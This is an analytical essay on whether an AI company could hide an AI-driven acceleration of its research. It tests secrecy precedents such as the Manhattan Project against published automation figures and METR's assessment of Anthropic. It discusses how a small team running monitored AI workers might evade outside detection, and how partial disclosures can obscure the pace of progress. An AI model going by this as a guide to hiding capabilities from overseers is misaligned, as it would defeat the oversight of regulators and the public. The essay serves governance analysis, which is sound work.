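# Where historical secrecy precedents fail as guides to concealed AI acceleration

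## Concealed AI acceleration and the secret programs it is compared with

Concealed AI acceleration is a speedup in AI progress that a company achieves by having AI systems do its research, while hiding the speedup's existence, size or cause from outsiders. There is little direct evidence on whether a company could hide a large speedup, so people who debate the question often reason from secret state programs of the twentieth century, above all the Manhattan Project.

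The Manhattan Project can be cited both for and against the view that an AI company could conceal its progress. The United States employed more than 100,000 people on the bomb and still surprised its own public with it in August 1945, which suggests that a software company with a few thousand researchers could keep a secret more easily. But Soviet spies had reported on the work from inside, so a secret that valuable may soon be stolen. Both inferences assume that a weapons program of the 1940s resembles an AI company of 2026 in the respects that matter for secrecy. Judging that first requires knowing what an AI company would be hiding.

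### Automation, internal deployment and the feedback loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four kinds of work: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation is the use of AI for any part of this work. It ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out the whole sequence.

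The share of research work that is automated can be a poor guide to how much the research has accelerated. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a research team's time, and an AI system makes only that part ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 55, so the team moves about 1.8 times as fast, even if AI writes practically all of its code. If the team was mostly waiting for computing time, the gain is even smaller. A company can therefore publish a high figure for automation and leave outsiders unsure how much faster its AI is improving.

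Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use the model too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, define the term more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The narrow case matters most for secrecy because the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them, and outsiders can test them then only if the company gives them access. For example, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its Claude models, includes a chart of code output per employee that marks when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep a growing number of their best systems for internal use, perhaps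 for as long as those systems stay in service. They based this forecast on companies' incentives and acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal deployment at the time.

Internal use matters beyond office efficiency because of a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop; its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company trains a model that is good at research and sets many copies of it to work, which in effect enlarges the research staff. The enlarged staff finds software improvements: better algorithms, better training data, and code that gets more out of the same chips. Those improvements go into the next model, which can do more of the research and do it faster, enlarging the staff again.

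Loops of this kind are old, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan, Winter and their co-authors say AI differs in how much of the work on its successor it takes over. They also stress that new hardware depends on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put an improved model back to work on research almost at once. If AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

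Several things could slow or stop the loop. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra workers duplicate one another's efforts. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and adding workers does not by itself increase the supply of either. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. A large training run can take three months or more, however capable its planners are. Whether each turn of the loop comes faster than the last depends on whether the growing workforce outweighs these frictions. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the level at which progress would feed on itself, though the newest systems were probably getting close.

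The extreme case of AI acceleration is what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Concealed acceleration does not require this, because a company in which people still choose every research direction could be moving several times faster than its competitors believe.

### How much AI research AI now does

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which began publishing measurements of its own automation in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and the division of computing power. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic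 says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by a Utah broadcaster. On this scale, which comes from the nonprofit Epoch AI, "leads" roughly means that the AI completes the work under only high-level human supervision. Claude had some part in more than 90% of the research but did not operate with full autonomy in any of the measured work. About 30,000 agents were running on the main internal platform at any one time.

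The rise from 1% to 26% in five months may be so steep partly because of how such a scale works. A task counts as led by AI only once the human role has shrunk to high-level supervision, so steady improvement can move a large amount of work past that threshold within a few months. The figure shows that people have handed over a good deal of the work to AI, but not that research goes 26 times faster, or even 26% faster.

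According to older figures from Anthropic, by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this number "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true effect was somewhat lower.

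Claude has come furthest on experiments whose goal someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic still found large gaps in Claude's ability to choose the goal, although they may be narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments when a person had led an investigation down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic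 chose moments when the human had gone wrong, the test is a better measure of the models' progress than of how they compare with people.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

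But an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent produces. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as measures like these. It aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

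A share of work led by AI cannot be converted into a ratio of running times, so readers cannot tell from these publications which company has automated more. The publications also do not give the rate at which AI systems improve. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published an outside estimate of that rate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate is about twice the rate of a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

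For nearly all these numbers, a company chose the measure, gathered the data and decided to publish. Such openness is recent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that AI labs rarely share data such as their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's own curve in December 2026, in response to one OpenAI had published the month before. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on the intelligence explosion, warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it, because companies use the relevant systems internally first.

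Figures that companies disclose voluntarily are poor evidence of what a company could conceal if it wanted to, so people look at organisations that wanted to keep secrets.

### Six precedents

A precedent, in this argument, is a past secret program that someone uses as evidence about a present or future one.

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. The US Army ran it from 1942, and it cost about two billion dollars. It had uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Most Americans first heard of it on 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

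The Soviet Union started a bomb program during the war, under the scientific leadership of the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and greatly enlarged it after Hiroshima. Spies in the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on so much information that the first Soviet device closely followed an American design. The Soviets tested it on 29 August 1949. A US Air Force plane picked up radioactive debris within days, and Truman announced the test that September.

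Colossus was an electronic computer that the engineer Tommy Flowers and a team at the British Post Office built for Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. From early 1944 it helped break the cipher that protected the German high command's messages. Ten were working by the end of the war, and the British government kept them secret until the 1970s.

By 1974, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics, beginning with Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in 1976, independently discovered and published the same ideas.

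The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian biotechnology organisation and employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not get a detailed inside account until 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

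The U-2 was a high-altitude spy plane that Lockheed built for the CIA in the mid-1950s. It began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and Soviet radar crews tracked it from the first missions. The American public, however, heard only that it was used for weather research. That cover story collapsed in May 1960, after a Soviet missile shot down Francis Gary Powers's plane.

### Five suspected disanalogies

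A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that invalidates an inference from one to the other. Most differences don't do this. For example, a general ran the Manhattan Project and chief executives run AI companies, but that alone doesn't affect whether a rival could find out about the work. Five differences look more serious. If they are real, two of them, software and compounding progress, would make concealment easier, or make it matter more, than the precedents suggest. The other three, fast diffusion, commercial pressure and mobile researchers, would make concealment harder.

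- AI acceleration is largely a matter of software. The bomb programs needed new reactors and uranium plants, and an outsider could hope to notice them. A better training method may need only code and computers that the company already runs.
- Diffusion, the spread of a method or capability by leak, theft, copying or independent discovery, may be much faster in AI. The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after the United States. An AI company with a secret method might have months.
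- Governments paid for the secret programs and could wait for results. AI companies depend on customers and investors, which puts them under pressure to release what they have built.
- AI researchers can resign and join a competitor. The scientists of Los Alamos lived in a closed town under wartime security, and Soviet weapons scientists had less freedom still.
- Progress in AI may compound. An atomic bomb did not help physicists to design the next one, whereas a better AI model can go straight to work on its successor, so a secret lead might grow where the older programs would lead one to expect it to shrink.

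## When a past case is evidence about a new one

Many people who doubt that an AI company could hide a large speedup rely on a short argument from history:

1. Large secret programs eventually come out.
2. A concealed speedup in AI research would be a large secret program.
3. So a concealed speedup would eventually come out.

The conclusion follows only if "large secret program" means the same thing in both premises. The Manhattan Project had a large budget, large factories and a large staff, and which of these matters depends on how secrets get out. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calls this kind of reasoning "the argument from loose lips" and lists the usual ways secrets escape. Participants leave evidence behind, blow the whistle out of moral outrage, or trade the story for a book contract or a plea deal. Journalists, government investigators and observant experts may also work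 it out from outside. The risk of an insider leak grows with the number of people who know the secret, whatever the program costs, and Ross accepts that the argument fails for small groups.

So the second premise supports the conclusion only if many people would know about the speedup, or if it would leave traces that outsiders could interpret. The blog post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* says some people think the first condition holds because a company would have to invest heavily, many employees would notice the acceleration, and hundreds of people cannot keep a secret. The post responds that a very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, and that the company could monitor those workers completely and erase their memories. Such a program would have an enormous computing budget, but very few people would be able to reveal it.

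No company had publicly reached that point by late 2026. People still supervised the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so many employees could probably tell that the work was speeding up. The old cause of exposure is still there, but it weakens as companies automate more of the research.

### Likenesses that matter

An analogy is strong when the new case shares whatever produced the result in the old one, but people often choose analogies on other grounds. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who studied the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam in *Analogies at War*, wrote that leaders pick their comparisons "on the basis of superficial similarities" (quoted in Hornstein 2021, *Afghanistanization*).

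For example, President Lyndon Johnson compared Vietnam to Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, after which he soon took more. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts that Johnson wrote in a note to himself that giving in over Vietnam would be "another Munich" and that Thailand would be next. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich. The lesson of Munich is that concessions encourage an enemy who plans further conquest. To apply it, Johnson needed to know whether North Vietnam had such plans, and he could not learn that from the fact that both crises involved a hostile government and a temptation to back down.

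The Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a routine for catching such mistakes in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) lists its five questions: What do we know about the situation? What is unclear? What are we presuming? How is the situation like the past event? How does it differ? Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) reports that May advised people to keep talking until they had at least three likenesses and three differences.

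Neustadt and May tried the routine on President Truman's response to North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Truman thought of Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria. The differences stand out once the local setting, the state of the world and American politics go into the two columns, according to The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*. Neustadt and May nevertheless supported Truman's initial decision, according to The New York Review of Books, so showing that an analogy is bad does not show that the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Their model of good practice was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Donato writes that John F. Kennedy's advisers took seriously the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, and dropped less useful parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

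For the Manhattan Project and an AI company, the routine might go as follows. AI companies are known to use their best models internally before the public gets them. It is unclear how many employees could work out the company's overall rate of progress. The presumption is that those who could would talk, and that outsiders would believe them. The likenesses include high stakes, rivals who want the secret, and managers with reasons to keep it. The differences include the five suspected disanalogies, such as fast diffusion and mobile researchers.

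A likeness or difference between the cases matters only if changing it would alter the chance that the secret gets out. High stakes, for instance, are a real likeness but leave the matter open, because they give some people a reason to talk and others a reason to keep quiet. Neustadt and May also suggested asking what new evidence would change a presumption. Here, a documented case of several hundred AI employees keeping a major advance quiet for a year would be a good candidate.

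### Secrets missing from the record

The first premise, that large secret programs come out, has a different weakness, which is that historians can study only the secrets that did come out. Nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, a point that Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, takes from the philosopher David Coady. Without knowing how many of those secrets there are, nobody can calculate what fraction of all secrets come out.

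Suppose that ten organisations start secret programs. Six come out within five years and four never do. A later historian finds only the six that came out and concludes that every secret program comes out within five years, when only six in ten did.

The mistake matters most to someone trying to interpret silence. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have a secret program or not, and five years pass without news of one. Four programs in ten stay hidden, so the probability of silence is 0.4 if there is a program and 1 if there is none. The chance that the company has a program therefore falls from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1), or about 29%, whereas under the historian's rule it would fall to zero.

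Real cases can stay hidden for decades. A historian counting secret wartime machines in 1965 would have left out Colossus, and a count of secret inventions in 1990 would have omitted GCHQ's cryptography, which is arguably a closer precedent for AI than the bomb is. Short-lived secrets are also undercounted, which biases the record in the other direction, because few people write the history of a secret that lasted a week. The famous programs are famous partly because their owners hid them unusually well. The record in the invented example is easy to correct, but nobody knows how many real cases of either kind are missing.

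The best-known attempt to put numbers on the first premise is Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p per year of giving it away, Grimes puts the chance of at least one fatal leak within t years at

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program (exposed after 6 years), the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated (25 years), and faulty forensic work at the FBI (6 years). The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million, and Grimes used the lowest. At that rate, a group can have at most about 2,500 members if it wants to keep the chance of a leak below 5% for five years.

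The choice among the three cases greatly changes the estimate. For an AI company where 3,000 people know the secret, Grimes's formula gives a 1.2% chance of a leak within a year at the lowest value of p and 41% at the highest. Grimes grants that using exposed cases may bias the estimates upwards, but thinks other cautious assumptions more than make up for this, and adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate was also exposed, so citing it doesn't address the bias.

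Hagen also objects to the headcounts, because Grimes counted an agency's whole staff when only a fraction of them may have known the secret. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) puts the atomic bomb project's peak employment at about 125,000, of whom the vast majority did not know its purpose. If all of them count as keepers of the secret, Grimes's formula gives a 70% chance of a fatal leak within three years, even at the lowest value of p. For an AI company, the useful number is likewise how many people could describe the speedup, which may be far below its total staff.

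A leak is not always enough either. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, and that agency employees also spoke up before Edward Snowden did in 2013, but Snowden had documents to prove it.

### Exposure that comes too late

Even if the first premise is true, "eventually" may be too late. Ross notes that people inside a conspiracy have reasons to stay quiet and that investigations take time, so a long list of ways for a secret to get out is no reason to expect it to get out soon. A statistical version of the argument, such as Grimes's, can predict early exposure only if enough people know the secret. Ross cites Grimes's later calculation that a plot by drug companies, health bodies and researchers to fake the COVID-19 pandemic would have a 95% chance of exposure within 40 weeks. But many conspiracies need only temporary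 and imperfect secrecy, another point Hagen takes from Coady. The builders of the atomic bomb, for example, needed secrecy for about three years.

An AI company might need much less time. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. The group expects company leaders to try to lengthen that delay once AI can match the best human experts at all cognitive work. These are a forecasting group's guesses, but they describe a delay long enough to matter here. If AI systems can make several years' worth of ordinary progress in half a year, the company may gain its advantage, or the public may be harmed, before a typical investigation finishes.

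If the six exposures among the ten invented programs are spread evenly over five years, about 6% of all the programs are exposed in the first six months. A secret that needs to last only that long would survive about 94% of the time, although six of the ten programs are exposed within five years. Even with Grimes's highest value of p and 3,000 people who know the secret, the chance of a leak within six months is only about 23%. The prospect of later exposure may still restrain executives who expect to have to explain themselves, but it does little to help a competitor or regulator who needed to act at the time.

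### The Manhattan Project comparison

Scholars who have criticised this comparison were mostly writing about calls for a new Manhattan Project, meaning a huge and urgent government effort. They considered only secondarily whether anyone could keep such an effort secret.

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) warned that people who invoke the bomb borrow the authority of its success. It listed five differences. First, physicists had worked out the basic science before the project began, whereas nobody yet understood the principles of intelligence. Second, the bomb was a well-defined problem, and everyone on the project knew after the Trinity test that they had solved it, but researchers do not agree on what would count as general AI. Third, migration from Europe and wartime mobilisation brought most of the leading experts together to pursue one goal, while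 AI experts work for businesses with different aims. Fourth, the bomb cost about $30 billion at 2019 prices, and no AI project was near that. Fifth, fear of a Nazi bomb gave the work an urgency that Martin and Halina thought AI lacked.

The point about money is now out of date, because *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* reports that OpenAI was able to raise $40 billion from investors in March 2025. Among the other differences, scattered experts and the absence of a common enemy make silence harder to enforce. But the lack of a clear finish line probably makes concealment easier, because a speedup is a change in a rate and may have no equivalent of the Trinity test to reveal it.

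Martin and Halina also found one strong likeness. Making a technology work is different from managing it well, and the people who build it may have little say in its use. The Franck Report, written by a group of physicists, urged the United States not to use the bomb militarily, but the government used it anyway. Martin and Halina proposed the electrical grid as a better overall comparison, because it grew piecemeal, began in private hands and later needed regulation. The grid may be a good guide to how AI will spread through an economy, but it is little help on secrecy because the companies that built it were not trying to hide it.

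Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy writing for the Federation of American Scientists, noticed people calling for Manhattan Projects on everything from cancer to nutritional supplements. He objected that they left out secrecy, which shaped the whole project. Secrecy hid a fivefold rise in cost and a change of purpose from deterring Germany to bombing Japan, but it failed to stop Soviet spies.

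He attributes Germany's and Japan's ignorance of the project largely to their weak intelligence work inside the United States, and notes that they missed many high-profile leaks. If so, the project stayed secret partly because these enemies were hardly looking. The project is then poor evidence about an AI company that competitors and foreign governments are watching closely.

### Why use imperfect precedents at all

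No precedent could pass a test that required a full match. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today’s U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a perfect analogy "a contradiction in terms". People who give up precedents do not necessarily reason better. They may rely instead on a feeling, unsupported by any case, that someone would have talked or that a well-run company can keep anything quiet. Donato argues that the lessons of history, despite their distortions, leave policymakers better off.

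Direct evidence about AI is not yet enough to make up for the limits of past cases. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that existing measurements are not enough to understand or forecast the automation of AI research. It warned that extreme acceleration might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

A single imperfect case can correct a sweeping belief. The secrecy of Colossus disproves the idea that a secret shared by many people always gets out within a few years, and Klaus Fuchs's spying disproves the idea that military security always keeps a rival out. Neither case has to resemble an AI company, because each is a counterexample to a universal claim. Estimating a probability, however, requires past cases that share the new case's causes of exposure, and some idea of how many similar secrets never came out.

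One vivid case can also replace an unfounded intuition with an unfounded certainty, as Munich seems to have done for Johnson. *Deciding How to Decide* (2015), an article on business decisions, recommends working from several analogies at once, which is a partial remedy. A pattern that holds for a bomb program, a codebreaking machine and a germ-weapons program is less likely to be peculiar to wartime America. But adding precedents does not remove selection bias, since all of them are secrets that eventually came out.

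## Hiding a program's existence, its speed or its methods

A secret program usually has more than one secret, and they can come out years apart. Outsiders may not know that the program exists. They may know that it exists but not how fast it is progressing, for instance whether a company's AI models are improving at the usual rate or three times as fast. Or they may know both but not how the program works, which for an AI company means its training methods, its data and how it divides research between people and machines.

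Someone can learn one of these secrets without learning the others. A spy who copies a bomb's design cannot tell from it how many bombs the factory makes each month, and a reporter who discovers a secret laboratory may not know what happens inside. A precedent is therefore evidence mainly about the kind of secret its program kept. The Manhattan Project hid its existence from the American public, which is weak evidence about whether a company can hide the speed of research that everyone knows it is doing.

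### Programs that gave up one secret and kept another

After Truman's announcement of 6 August 1945, Americans were astonished to learn of an operation that rivalled their car industry in plant, payroll and workforce, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Six days later the government published a long account of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on its early stages. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had ordered the account before the bombings. The Smyth Report named the sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained nuclear fission and the chain reaction, according to the Nuclear Museum.

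In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Atomic Archive), Smyth gives a democratic reason for publishing. He argues that citizens are responsible for national policy and can decide it wisely only if they are informed, so he wrote for the scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to everyone else. He also admits that secrecy affected the report's detail and emphasis. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, finds this careful balancing of openness and secrecy from the beginning of the document.

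Smyth's book emphasized physics. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* argues that the physics was relatively simple, and that the hard part was making the bomb detonate and sustain fission. That took chemistry, engineering and metallurgy, which Smyth mostly left out. The book did not mention implosion, the Nagasaki bomb's technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives. "Misinformation" seems too strong, since the preface told readers that things were missing, but few of them seem to have noticed the gaps, and some accused Smyth of giving away too much. Groves warned in a foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. In a piece published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, Smyth recalled that the book was to be called "Atomic Bombs" until someone judged even those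 words too revealing.

From then on, anyone could learn that the United States made atomic bombs and read how fission worked, but the production rate was still secret. According to figures the government declassified much later, the country had 9 bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. An outsider at the end of 1948 could have known the program's history and basic physics without knowing that the stockpile had nearly quadrupled in a year.

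Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, are a later example of a program that the government acknowledged but kept partly secret. After press reports, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed on 22 August 1980 that the United States had developed the technology, but he did not explain how it worked. The F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, flew ten months later, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. For eight years, then, the public knew that stealth aircraft were possible but had no official confirmation that the F-117 existed. Similarly, people may know that a company uses AI to do research but not know about the particular unreleased model that does most of that research.

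### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders normally have nothing to check a company's account of its own speed against. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best test so far because the evaluators saw internal data and could compare it with what the public had been told.

By then it was publicly known that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company had published its own figures, and on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, as Chan and Huamani report. METR was trying to find out how large the speedup was and how much of it came from AI.

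A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that adds measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model to this list.

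*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. They learned about those models from Anthropic's records and staff. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. The assessment therefore tests how much outsiders can learn from a company that chooses to cooperate, and a company that wanted to mislead its evaluators would be harder to measure.

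Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. At those rates, one year would bring as much progress as about 16 months or three years did before.

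The public part of the evidence is a benchmark estimate. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on that scale before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models to compare.

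Other reasonable choices gave quite different estimates. For example, different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was.

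So the benchmarks alone do not establish a doubling. METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish, so a reader who accepts "about twice" is partly trusting the people who saw that evidence.

METR could place Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included, and newer unreleased models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

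A one-time jump in progress and a lasting increase in its rate can look the same at first. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some scale and then gain 20 in one year. If that was a one-time jump, they will gain 10 points the next year, but if the rate has doubled, they will gain 20. Outsiders who have to wait for the next public release learn which it was later than the company does.

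### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit to AI.

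The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the increase of 1. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). This assumes that the contributions add up, which they may not, because new staff might get more done with AI than without it.

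According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speedup therefore seems to come from people working with AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more.

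A doubling of progress also implies a much larger speedup in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates its size. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument starts from "effective compute", a measure of AI capability that multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the methods:

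effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods

The rate of progress is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If progress doubles to four units while training compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must be improving three times as fast as before. If methods were originally the larger contributor, the required increase is smaller, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

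Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast, with no extra computing power, then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find over time, Cotra suggests that the multiple needed by October might be about ten. Anthropic staff gave a similar average, about 12, in informal polls that METR treated as very loose evidence.

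Cotra's figures depend heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If experiments matter more than labour, the same progress would require an even larger labour speedup. But the calculation is useful because it shows that an employee who says work is going ten times faster and a company that says its models are improving twice as fast could be describing the same situation. An outsider who has only one of the two numbers needs a model like Cotra's to estimate the other, and Anthropic kept back the evidence that would test the model.

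### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic reported in its August 2026 Risk Report, three months before METR's assessment appeared, that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026), a financial news service, noted that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

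METR also read the private version, whose central estimate was just below two, as Brinsa recounts. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

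The public sentence was true on Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could not have known whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. A company at 1.97 would probably pass two much sooner than one at 1.2. A company can therefore keep its speed fairly private by publishing a true upper limit and leaving out how close it is to that limit.

METR's November figure of about two compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while the company's August statement, as Benzinga describes it, compared research with AI to research without it. The figure therefore doesn't show that the statement was false. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the comparison with and without AI gives about 1.7, which is still less than two.

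The choice of comparison matters because Anthropic's safety rules also use a factor of two. According to Cotra, under the July 2026 version of these rules, the company crosses a threshold when it observes or expects its capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of automated research rather than extra computing power or other inputs. METR's estimate of about two bears directly on this threshold because the baseline is a past pace. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In a filing for its stock-market listing in the week of METR's report, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

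METR itself was more cautious than Cotra. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. If so, the warning was due in July, and the public first learned in November that it might have been missed.

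Anthropic's public evidence had been even weaker earlier in the year. In a May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of later evidence. It also pointed out that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it, and it spent the autumn measuring that kind of acceleration.

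### Why Anthropic kept back the evidence

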